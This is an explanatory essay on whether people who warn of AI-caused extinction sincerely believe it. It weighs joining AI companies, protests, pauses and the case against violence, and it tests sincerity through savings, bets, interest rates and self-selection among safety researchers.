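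Others thought the drawbacks of joining were too great. One critic, who resigned from the AI safety research centre Constellation in response, argued that AI companies had captured the safety field and that people with ties to the companies stop describing them honestly. Christiano's history gives this worry some support. He confirmed in the comments that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had never addressed it publicly. Another commenter had taken this as a sign that he would be less willing to blow the whistle, but found his explanation reasonable.

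A different commenter suggested a division of labour in which some people give up part of their public voice to gain influence inside powerful institutions, while others stay independent. This works only if enough credible people stay independent and the insiders are willing to resign if they find they have no real influence.

### Hunger strikes outside company offices

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, saying that "we are in an emergency". Michaël Trazzi started another outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him.

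Reichstadter called on Anthropic to stop at once and help repair the harm it had done. Trazzi instead asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing new frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. A company that says it builds AI only because its rivals do can answer Reichstadter that they would continue without it. But it has no obvious reason to refuse Trazzi, because the promise he requested would require it to stop only if its competitors did too.

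Neither company agreed. Like Marks and Carlsmith, the strikers hoped to influence the developers, but without working for them. They also relied on the consciences of the companies' leaders, so a hunger strike makes more sense against leaders who admit the risk than against leaders who think it is nonsense.

### Whether somebody else would build it anyway

Several leading AI companies exist partly because their founders feared what would happen if somebody else built powerful AI. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year, and the email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, left and founded Anthropic as a safer developer. Musk, who according to Axios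 has put the risk as high as 20 percent, started xAI in 2023.

Each founder could say that the race would continue without him. But each new company gave the others another competitor to fear, so founders who acted on this argument helped create the race they assumed would happen anyway.

A simple model shows when a careful company does any good by joining. Suppose that somebody will certainly build superintelligence, that the existing companies would have a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and that a more careful newcomer would have a 10 percent chance. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall risk is

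⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20% ≈ 16.7%

This is lower than 20 percent. But the extra competition may make the existing companies rush. If that raises their risk from 20 to 25 percent, the total is ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 25% = 20%, so the newcomer hasn't reduced the risk. The case for entering is also weaker if there is a chance that nobody else would have built superintelligence. If that chance is one in four, staying out would have kept the risk at 15 percent.

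In Fortune (2025), Amodei called the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely an "outrageous lie." The case for Anthropic requires only that he expects it to be safer than whichever company would otherwise lead AI development.

Individual employees face the same question on a smaller scale. If an almost equally good researcher takes over Coxon's work, his departure slows Anthropic very little. Being easy to replace therefore makes staying in capabilities work less harmful and resigning less useful, except as a public signal. The argument also applies to safety staff. If Hubinger excuses a capabilities researcher because someone else would do her job, he can't take full credit for his own work unless people who could do it well are much scarcer.

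Philosophers have long argued about whether it is acceptable to do harmful work that someone else would otherwise do. Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist named George, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and make faster progress. Someone who looks only at consequences should tell George to accept. Williams objected that George is responsible for his own actions in a different way than he is for what another chemist does in his place. Williams's view makes Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic easy to understand, even if it changed nothing there.

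Companies may also be able to replace employees one at a time but not all at once. Coxon told the Stanford audience that companies give "lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, the 1,300 people who signed the July letter have a power together that none of them has alone, though each may still decide that her own resignation would be pointless.

Carlsmith considers a similar argument about companies, based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other but would both be better off if both cooperated than if both betrayed. On this argument, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow, and stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will keep going whatever anyone else does, so they wouldn't match Anthropic's restraint. This is a reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, but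 it doesn't justify refusing an enforceable agreement that binds those developers too.

### Whether there is time, and whether a pause is possible

Coxon, Marks and Carlsmith largely agree about the state of alignment research, and none of them thinks that researchers have a reliable alignment method now. Marks describes the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", as making AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors, and Carlsmith describes it similarly. Coxon calls alignment the most pressing subject that scientists could study.

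People who give extinction the same probability, say 30 percent, can still disagree about what a few more years of research would achieve. Someone who thinks a lot of work on the latest models might solve the problem has a strong reason to join a company that has them. Someone who thinks a solution will take decades would benefit much less from that access and has more reason to campaign for a long halt.

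They may also differ about whether governments can bring about a halt. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports. But in an essay published the day before, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development did not mean halting training or technical progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, had already criticised an earlier Amodei essay for taking the danger seriously while discouraging remedies that would require too much sacrifice.

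A company's chief executive has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but he could also hold it sincerely if he expects any halt to be badly enforced and to favour the least scrupulous developers. Carlsmith is more supportive of restraint, but he doesn't want humanity to depend on it entirely. Safety research provides a fallback if a pause fails, and a pause prepared in advance could give slow research more time. It therefore makes sense for worried people to divide themselves between the two, even if they all have the same beliefs.

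### What superintelligence could be worth to people now alive

A person can put a high probability on AI causing disaster and still think that delaying AI would lead to deaths. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate, Fortune reports, rose from 50 percent to about 95 percent within three or four years. Amodei gives this as a reason he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down.

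The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the fear of AI, develops this thought in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Considering only the interests of people already alive, he argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. Everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine, and superintelligence might provide one.

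In his simplest comparison, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it is built and doesn't cause extinction, they could expect about 1,400 years, the average if their risk of dying stayed as low as a healthy young adult's. Building it therefore increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

People with a credence of 0.1 may still have reason to want superintelligence delayed, because the 97 percent figure only compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.7 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay is about as bad for people now alive as adding 0.7 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Three years' delay would be about as bad as adding two points, so it would be worthwhile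 if three years of safety research cut the risk from ten percent to five, but not if it only cut the risk to nine.

Under many assumptions, the best policy in Bostrom's more detailed models is to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly to make it safe. Carlsmith writes in a footnote that even a completely selfish person would probably do better if developers delayed superintelligence by at least a few years. Bostrom and Carlsmith could agree on today's risk and still disagree about how quickly research would reduce it or when a pause would be most useful.

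For people who also count future generations, a few years' delay is a tiny part of what is at stake, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth waiting for. A longtermist who puts that risk at ten percent may therefore join a protest, while a 70-year-old with the same credence who cares mostly about people now alive may want to accelerate AI.

### Whether sincere believers would turn to violence

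Some critics think that nobody really believes these warnings. They argue that anyone convinced that a few companies had a ten percent chance of killing everyone would use force to stop them, and almost nobody does. Other critics accept that people believe the warnings and worry that this belief will inspire attacks.

A high credence in AI-caused extinction does not justify violence, for both ethical and practical reasons. But a few people have been accused of threats or violence against AI companies or their executives. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone formerly involved with a protest group.

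Most people accept that one must not do certain things to others, even to prevent a greater harm. Self-defence is an exception, but only when the threat is imminent, force is necessary and the force is likely to work. An attack on an AI developer meets none of these conditions. By the attacker's own estimate of ten percent, the victim would probably never have caused a catastrophe. There are also peaceful alternatives, including legislation, strikes and public protest. The critics assume that a believer must do whatever has the highest expected value, without any moral limits, but hardly anyone follows that rule.

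Even someone who did think that way would have strong reasons to reject violence. Companies can replace executives and repair offices, and an attack on one developer wouldn't stop its rivals. Violence would also make companies more secretive and give governments a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as a security threat. The most promising remedies, such as a treaty or a law that limits training, need wide public support, and attacks would destroy that support. People like Coxon would find it harder to speak out, because companies could portray any warning as incitement.

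People also have reason to distrust the calculation itself. Carlsmith says that people who think they can do good inside a harmful institution should adjust for their own biases and for "time-worn heuristics". The case for caution is far stronger when people have talked themselves into hurting others, because the harm is certain and immediate, the benefit depends on a long chain of guesses, and those who reasoned their way to political violence were usually wrong about what it would achieve.

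Critics sometimes point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to enforce an international ban on large training runs by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. A reasonable objection is that this might start a war. But he was proposing that states enforce a treaty, as they sometimes do with nuclear weapons. Someone can support that without supporting violence by individuals, just as people can support laws that police enforce without taking the law into their own hands.

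People have feared human extinction before without becoming violent. Bertrand Russell thought nuclear weapons could wipe out humanity, and he responded with books, speeches and sit-down protests. In 1961, at 89, he went to prison for a week for encouraging civil disobedience.

The absence of violence is very weak evidence of insincerity. If one in a thousand sincere believers would turn violent, and nobody who merely professed the belief would, then learning that someone is peaceful lowers the odds that she is sincere by only 0.1%.

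## Savings, children and other private choices as a test of sincerity

Critics who doubt that people with high credences mean what they say often point to how those people live. They argue that someone who expects the world to end should save less, borrow more and plan less for old age. Many people who warn about AI still pay into pensions and start families, so the critics conclude that these people don't believe their own warnings.

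The psychologist Paul Bloom tried this test on a computer science professor who had told a festival audience that AI had a 99 percent chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years. Bloom asked the professor whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. He dodged the questions, and Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived. Less than two weeks after Hubinger's statement, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether it was still worth investing in a pension, though the answer is very different at 10 percent than at 99 percent.

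### How much less a believer should save

If the risk is the same every year, a credence of p in extinction within ten years corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/10). For a credence of ten percent, this is about 1.05 percent. If the risk continued at that rate, humanity would have a 73 percent chance of surviving the next thirty years, so a 35-year-old who plans to retire at 65 would probably need her pension.

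To estimate how much the risk of extinction should change how much someone saves, suppose she is dividing a sum of money between now and retirement. Suppose each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her well-being, and she would split the money equally if AI posed no threat. The best share to save is then s/(1 + s), where s is the chance that humanity lasts until she retires.

| Credence in extinction within ten years | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting thirty years | Best share to set aside |
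| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 73% | 42% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 42% | 30% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 12.5% | 11% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At ten percent, she should save about a sixth less than she otherwise would. A yearly fund charge of 1.05 percent would do similar damage to her pension, leaving her after thirty years with 73 percent of what she would have had. People complain about such charges, but few give up on pensions because of them. Nobody could detect a cut of a sixth from one person's accounts, because savings differ by much more than that among people with equal incomes for other reasons.

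If she put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 90 percent, she should save almost nothing for retirement. Bloom's question was therefore fair to ask a man who put it at 99 percent, but it would reveal very little about Hubinger.

The deadline matters too. The Irish Times headline combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Ten percent in four years is a risk of 2.6 percent a year, and if that continued, humanity would have only a 45 percent chance of lasting thirty years. A person may instead think the danger will be over in ten years because superintelligence will have arrived by then and proved safe. If her credence in extinction is ten percent, she should give humanity a 90 percent chance of lasting thirty years and set aside 47 percent of the money. Even if her credence is 90 percent, she should set aside 9 percent.

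Some believers defend their pensions by saying that their plans only matter if humanity survives, so they may as well plan for survival. This reasoning works for choices that involve no sacrifice if the world ends, but saving does involve one, because money kept out of a pension can pay for a holiday next month.

### Retirement savings

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he didn't put money into his 401(k), a tax-favoured retirement account that many American employers offer, because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, similarly told the same reporter that by the time he could use any retirement savings, he expected everything to be fully automated, if humans were still around.

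Soares appears to pass the critics' test. He and Yudkowsky confirm in *What does it do to your daily life* that neither of them pays into a 401(k), but they add that this "isn't very informative" because they have enough money to retire tomorrow even if the world lasts into their old age. Skipping a 401(k) costs someone that well off little more than a tax break. Soares and Yudkowsky consider their careers better evidence, and Soares took a job at a third of his previous salary to work on the problem.

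Hendrycks's reason is only partly about extinction. A person who saw no chance of extinction might still skip a pension because she expected AI to make everyone rich. Another might save more than usual because she expected AI to take her job and make investments the only source of income. How much someone saves is therefore poor evidence of her credence in extinction, even when AI is the reason for her choice.

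Whole workplaces may share such habits. At a party in London in 2022, an alignment researcher told an acquaintance that nobody at his organisation paid more than the minimum into their pension, despite government incentives to save, because they all doubted they would need it. The acquaintance later recounted this in an online essay, warning that their memory was imperfect. Even if the account is accurate, the staff may have had other reasons to save little, since many young people who have never thought about superintelligence contribute the minimum because rent is high.

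Two people who replied to the essay said they were still paying into pensions. A third regretted every contribution after seeing the new AI models of early 2024. Another joked that people who work on preventing catastrophes could think of their pension as a performance bonus. The comparison is accurate, since the pension will be worth something only if humanity survives.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence would very likely kill everyone if someone built it soon, but he tells worried readers to keep saving most of what they otherwise would. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he argues that a normal future could still happen, and that money would also help people influence an abnormal one. He also thinks transformative AI may not arrive in his lifetime, which makes his advice easier to reconcile with his fears.

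Mowshowitz also notes that Americans can empty a retirement account early by paying a 10 percent penalty plus the tax due. After enough years, the tax advantages are worth more than the penalty. An employer match could make the account worthwhile even sooner. People with very high credences in extinction may therefore have good financial reasons to use these accounts, though not to leave the money there until they are 65.

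The same question came up during the Cold War. Mowshowitz mentions that employees of the RAND Corporation, which helped plan American nuclear strategy, were known for not contributing to their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough. Daniel Ellsberg, who lived to 92, was one of those who turned down RAND's pension plan.

### Having children

A couple who believe the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent per decade should think that a child born today has a 17 percent chance of dying in one before turning 18. At 90 percent per decade, the chance is about 98 percent. Either belief would be terrible for a parent to hold, but it wouldn't settle whether to have the child.

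Mowshowitz advises people to have children. He thinks children make the world better even if it then ends, and writes that he "would much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all". Someone with the same credence might think it wrong to bring a child into such danger. The two disagree about the value of a short life, so whether they have children reveals little about how likely they think extinction is. Through most of history, close to half of all children died before adulthood, and their parents certainly knew that children often died. (They also had much less control over whether to have any.)

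Other worried people find it harder to decide whether to have children. In one online discussion of how fears about AI had changed people's plans, a participant felt torn about it but still gave practical advice on retirement accounts and saving for a house.

Parents also have to decide what to tell their children. Mowshowitz says he wouldn't hide the danger from his own, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he sees no use in telling a child that she may not get to grow up, because it would only upset her. A visitor who saw ordinary family life in such a home could easily conclude that the parents weren't worried.

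### Distress

Some people with high credences suffer a great deal. One person sought counselling after coming to expect advanced AI about twenty years sooner, a shift that took only a few months. They compared the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis that hardly anyone else recognised. Antidepressants helped. They still save for retirement, but they now spend more freely, throw more parties, donate only to reducing existential risk and have moved into work on AI. Judging this person's sincerity by their retirement savings alone would miss both the distress and the changes in how they live.

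The essayist who wrote about the minimum pensions put the chance of doom at about 20 percent in early 2023 and woke most mornings with a vague sense of dread. The essayist saw several possible causes, including the dark winter, a general tendency to anxiety and a project without secure funding. The same essay describes a doctoral student in machine learning who was horrified by the thought that AI would kill him, and lonely because nobody in his lab took it seriously. A year later he had left the programme and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him.

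The student's recovery suggests that distress is a poor measure of belief. His credence seems to have stayed high while his mood improved, perhaps because he had got away from colleagues who thought he was being silly. Distress is good evidence that a person isn't just repeating a fashionable opinion, but we can't infer much from calm, since people with serious illnesses often get used to them without doubting the diagnosis.

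Mowshowitz argues that living in dread makes people less able to help, and that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a few weeks and then feels empty. He also describes people he knew who once acted on extreme predictions and later regretted it. He thinks they had mostly convinced one another.

### Borrowing money and never paying it back

Critics also ask why believers don't take out huge loans, which they would never have to repay if extinction came first. Suppose a woman borrows $100 for ten years at 10 percent interest, with everything due at the end. She will owe $259. If she gives extinction a 10 percent chance within the ten years, her expected repayment is $233, so the loan is only slightly more attractive to her than to someone who expects no extinction. At 90 percent, her expected repayment is $26, and she should borrow as much as she can, unless she is very worried about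 being bankrupt if the world survives.

Soares and Yudkowsky reply that no bank would lend to someone who planned to spend the money on campaigning or luxuries and expected to be dead when the loan was due, and they refuse to lie about their plans. This is a good answer for enormous loans, but mortgage lenders don't ask borrowers for their views on superintelligence, so a believer with a good salary can honestly take out a long mortgage. That is the one kind of large debt that Mowshowitz thinks may make sense.

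Even a mortgage has limited appeal for someone who expects extinction, because repayments start within weeks and she would pay back a good deal before any disaster. Mowshowitz adds that a person who borrows until 2033 and intends to repay has to keep enough money to do so in case the world is still there, so she can't spend much more than before. A person who gives extinction a ten percent chance has little to gain from heavy borrowing and could lose her home.

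### Betting on doom

The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have challenged people who predict doom to bet on their predictions. A believer who is right can't collect on an ordinary bet, because she and the person who owes her the money would both be dead. Cowen has suggested betting in financial markets, by selling shares short or buying contracts that pay out when prices swing. This helps her only if other investors become frightened early enough for her to spend the profit. If AI companies prosper until the week they lose control of their systems, she will have lost her money by the time her prediction comes true.

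A bet on extinction can work if the sceptic pays first. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity was still around at the start of 2030. The bet is a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, with nothing to repay if everyone dies. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have earned 3 percent a year above inflation on his money, he should have accepted only if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above about 27 percent. The bet gives some evidence that his credence is high, though $100 is too little to rule out fun or publicity as the motive.

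If the believer puts the chance of extinction within ten years at ten percent, the fair version of this bet is almost identical to an ordinary loan. She should be willing to pay about one percentage point more interest per year than she would if she thought extinction impossible. But she might refuse to pay, lose her job or die in a car crash, so the sceptic would probably want more than one extra point for an unsecured ten-year loan to a private person. They may then find no terms that suit them both, even if both are sincere.

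### The followers of Harold Camping

The best experiment on whether people believe their own predictions of the end of the world involved followers of Harold Camping, a radio preacher in California who announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. One of Camping's followers, a retired transport worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements to warn people.

Shortly before the date, economists offered some of Camping's followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks, when the date would have passed. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, describe the experiment as the first, to their knowledge, to measure religious beliefs with real financial incentives. Nearly all took the $5, even when the alternative was $500. Members of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which also expects Christ to return but sets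 no date, were usually willing to wait for a moderately larger payment.

If a follower trusted the researchers to pay and cared only about the money, choosing $5 now over $500 later implies a credence of at least 99 percent that the later payment would be worthless. But a follower with private doubts might also have refused the $500, because he feared losing his salvation by betting against the prophecy or didn't want to look faithless. The study treats faith partly as something people want to have, as in Pascal's argument that believing in God is a good wager. The sample was also small. Still, the results are hard to explain if Camping's followers were only pretending to believe his prophecy, which turned out to be false.

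The same offer couldn't test the sincerity of a person who says she gives AI-caused extinction a ten percent chance over ten years. Her risk of dying from AI in the next four weeks would be about 0.08 percent, so she should want only about 0.4 cents extra to wait for her $5. She would take the $500 whether or not she was sincere, and an economist would learn only that she didn't share the belief of Camping's followers.

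### Saving when people expect to die early

If a ten percent credence in AI-caused extinction should make people save slightly less, the way to test their sincerity is to compare the savings of many people with different credences. Researchers have made such comparisons for other threats to life.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews several studies of how people respond to changes in their life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and lengthened people's lives, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, researchers corrected overly pessimistic beliefs about life expectancy, and people then invested more in farming and livestock. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills people at around 60, were 30 percentage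 points less likely to finish college. So people change their long-term plans when they expect a shorter life. But the changes in life expectancy were large, and each person could expect the rest of the world to carry on.

Fear of nuclear war is a closer match. The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that it had made Americans less willing to put off spending. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he found a large and statistically significant effect on private saving but didn't consider the evidence conclusive. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added several measures of the perceived threat to a standard model of saving. The effect of fear is hard to isolate this way because the United States has only one postwar history, in which inflation, taxes and much else changed along with the fear.

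Comparing individuals avoids that problem. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who considered nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, and they also planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. Chow and colleagues mistakenly report this finding as the opposite. The relationship remained after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, though some other trait could still make people both fearful and bad at saving.

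Russett and Slemrod also cite a Gallup poll from the end of 1983, in which 52 percent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or higher. Most of them presumably still went to work and paid their mortgages. The later surveys suggest that such fears did affect people's finances, but too little for a casual observer to tell that the fears were sincere. A world war also needn't kill everyone, so even someone who was sure one was coming had some reason to save.

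Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI. A researcher could ask safety workers and other engineers of similar age and income how much they save, and check whether savings fall as credences rise. At a credence of ten percent the expected difference is small, so the study would need many participants.

### Interest rates

Chow and colleagues apply the test to everyone at once. If investors expected AI to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. Investors who expected AI to make them rich would also save less, since they would need the money less later on. Either belief should therefore raise real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. In a standard economic model,

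real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth rate

where θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, growth of 30 percent a year, the benchmark in the paper for AI that goes well, adds 30 percentage points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post. They pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

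The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.92 percent on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). A ten percent risk of extinction per decade would add about 1.1 points to the yield, so the rise of 1.3 points is roughly what one would see if investors had gone from seeing no risk to sharing Hubinger's credence.

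Bond investors almost certainly haven't priced in a high risk of AI-caused extinction. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise in real yields to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. The ten-year real yield rose by 0.29 percentage points in the ten days to 16 November, more than a quarter of the effect that a ten percent extinction risk would have. Other influences on the bond market could therefore easily hide a general belief in a ten percent risk, but a general belief in a 90 percent risk would add about 26 points, which is too much to hide.

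AI news hasn't moved rates in the direction the simple model predicts, either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

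Under the simple model, this would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth, or made them think extinction or extreme abundance less likely. It would be strange for good news about AI progress to do that. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds, or investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances, making its debt safer. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, so bond yields are an unreliable guide to what investors believe about AI.

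Bond prices mostly reflect the beliefs of the people who own most of the world's wealth, so even a perfect reading of them would reveal little about what AI safety workers believe. A few thousand safety workers could all sell their bonds without noticeably changing the price.

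## How self-selection raises the average credence among safety researchers

If people who worry about AI-caused extinction are more likely to join the field, safety researchers could be far more worried than other computer scientists even if none of them had exaggerated, copied a colleague or made a mistake.

Suppose a large group of computer scientists each spend a weekend reading about AI, then write down an honest estimate of the chance that it causes human extinction. The typical estimate is 3 percent. Everyone whose estimate is above 10 percent goes into safety work, and the rest return to their old jobs.

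The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). (Estimates near zero have much more room to vary upwards than downwards, and log-odds even this out.) In log-odds, 3 percent is −3.48 and ten percent is −2.20. Suppose the estimates follow a normal distribution around −3.48 with a standard deviation of one, so that about two thirds of people fall between 1 and 8 percent. The threshold for joining is then 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, and about one person in ten lies beyond it. Their average is

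−3.48 + φ(1.28) ÷ [1 − Φ(1.28)] ≈ −3.48 + 1.75 = −1.73

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below that point. Log-odds of −1.73 correspond to a probability of about 15 percent.

The field's average is five times the typical estimate, although nobody changed her mind after the weekend. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. If several oil companies each honestly estimate what a drilling site is worth, the highest bidder will usually be one that overestimated it.

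### What a poll of safety researchers would miss

An outsider who polled only the people who joined might conclude that computer scientists who have thought about AI put the risk at 15 percent. She would also overestimate how much they agree. The joiners' estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.4, less than half that of the whole group, because nobody with a low estimate joined. Their agreement would look like a consensus the field had reached through debate.

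She would also learn little about the wider population from the poll. The table below keeps the same spread and threshold and changes only the typical estimate.

| Typical estimate in the population | Share who join | Joiners' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 3% | 10% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |

When the population becomes ten times as worried, the joiners' average credence rises by only about half, but the number of joiners rises sixtyfold. In this example, the outsider would learn more by counting safety researchers than by asking them for their credences. In reality a count is less useful, because most people with high credences do other work. If only a random one in twenty of those above the threshold joined, the joiners would still average 15 percent, but the field would be one-twentieth as large.

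The medians in the polls of real safety workers were 20 to 30 percent, though for broader outcomes than extinction. Selection alone could produce figures about that high. If the standard deviation in the example were 1.5 instead of 1, the joiners would average about 20 percent. This doesn't prove selection explains the polls, but it means we can't infer from them that doing safety research makes people more worried.

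### Whether estimates differ because of noise or knowledge

The outsider can't just replace 15 percent with 3 percent, because the right correction depends on why the estimates differed in the first place.

Their estimates may differ only because of noise. Everyone read the same articles, but some people were in a gloomy mood that weekend and others skimmed the difficult parts. In that case, the joiners are the people with the largest upward errors, and the outsider should use 3 percent. If the joiners find out that this is why they disagree with everyone else, they should use 3 percent too.

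The estimates may instead differ because people knew different things. Perhaps the joiners had seen worrying experiments that the others hadn't, and everyone drew the right conclusion from what they knew. In that case the joiners' evidence does support 15 percent on average, and an outsider who lowered their figure to correct for self-selection would be ignoring that evidence.

A mixture is more likely. Suppose each estimate is what the person's evidence supports plus a random error, that both are normally distributed, and that differences in evidence account for a share k of the variance. On average, the joiners' evidence then supports log-odds of

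−3.48 + k × 1.75

If k is one half, this comes to −2.6, or about 7 percent.

Nobody knows what k is for AI risk. Field's finding that people who know the safety literature worry somewhat more suggests that k could be above zero, but selection could produce the same correlation. The outsider would also need to know what the people who stayed out of safety research know. A biologist may have a low estimate because she understands how hard it would be to kill everyone with a virus, and the people who joined may never have spoken to her.

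Even a perfect correction for noise would only recover what the population thinks. If most people spent only a weekend thinking about the question, 3 percent could be far too high or far too low.

### Why so many philosophers of religion believe in God

Philosophers of religion are a well-studied example of specialists who disagree with their wider profession. In late 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers for *What do philosophers believe?* (2014). The philosopher Helen De Cruz reports in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018) that 72.3 percent of the philosophers of religion in Bourget and Chalmers's sample were theists, compared with 11.6 percent of the other philosophers. The sample included only 47 philosophers of religion, but two later surveys, which included 271 and 119, also found large gaps.

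Theists could take this as support for their view, since philosophers of religion know the arguments about God's existence best and perhaps everyone else should defer to them. Philosophers debated this online after De Cruz published some early results, and *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012) reports that the main reply appealed to self-selection, along with motivated reasoning and confirmation bias. The self-selection explanation is that people who already believe in God are more likely to want to spend their careers on the subject.

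De Cruz later tested this by asking 139 philosophers of religion why they had specialised in the field and whether their beliefs had changed. Of these, 43.9 percent cited their religious upbringing or identity, while only 7.2 percent mentioned a wish to defend or spread their views.

Only 11 of the 85 theists in the sample had once been atheists or agnostics, fewer than one would expect if studying the arguments turned people into theists. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been religious. If none of these 23 people had changed their minds, the sample would have contained about 86 theists instead of 85, so conversions can't explain why theists are so common. But the survey relied on people's memories, and it missed anyone who lost their faith and left the field.

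Nobody seems to have done a similar survey of AI safety researchers. Many of them would probably say they were worried before they applied for their jobs, but the field's founders had no community of worried people to join. Eliezer Yudkowsky set up what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and changed his mind about the danger within a few years. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks before he began to warn about them. Such converts are better evidence of the danger than lifelong believers, because their earlier work gave them no reason to expect a disaster. But journalists write about these converts, while researchers who quietly became less worried may go unnoticed.

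### Who listens to the end

Selection can also continue after someone takes an interest in a subject. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, reposts the main passages of an essay of the same name by the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell explains why the title, a common complaint about sceptics, can be misleading.

When people hear an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money, some find the first argument for it weak and move on. The rest raise objections, hear replies, and decide again whether to continue. How convincing they find each argument depends partly on its strength and partly on chance. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, and hardly any sceptics have heard the later arguments.

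For example, suppose the case for a claim has five steps, each person has an 80 percent chance of finding any given step convincing, and people stop listening once a step fails to convince them. Of 1,000 people, 800 get past the first step and about 410 reach the last, which 328 of them accept. In a poll of everyone who heard the whole case, 80 percent would say they believe the claim. But if all 1,000 people had listened to the end, only 328 would have accepted every step.

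The believers would also feel sure that the sceptics are wrong. There are 672 sceptics, but they left at different steps, and at every step most people disagree with those who left. To the believers, each sceptic therefore seems to have made an obvious mistake.

Self-selection can raise the average credence whether the claim is true or false. Fewer people drop out when the arguments are strong, so it would help to know how many leave at each step, but nobody keeps a record. The closest thing to one is Gates's interviews with AI researchers. More than half accepted each of the two main arguments, which is a respectable share for such a strange conclusion. But they heard only the opening arguments, and someone can agree that an argument is valid without giving extinction anything near a ten percent chance.

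Raemon, a reader of the repost, replied that he had been persuaded partly by reading critics' replies to the arguments for AI risk. He had read them over about four years, and thought many of the critics didn't even understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that this is some evidence for the arguments, but thought selection limits how much anyone can learn from it. I think Noosphere89 is right.

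A critic who gives up after the first argument will write a reply that ignores the later ones, so one would expect poor replies even if the claim were false.

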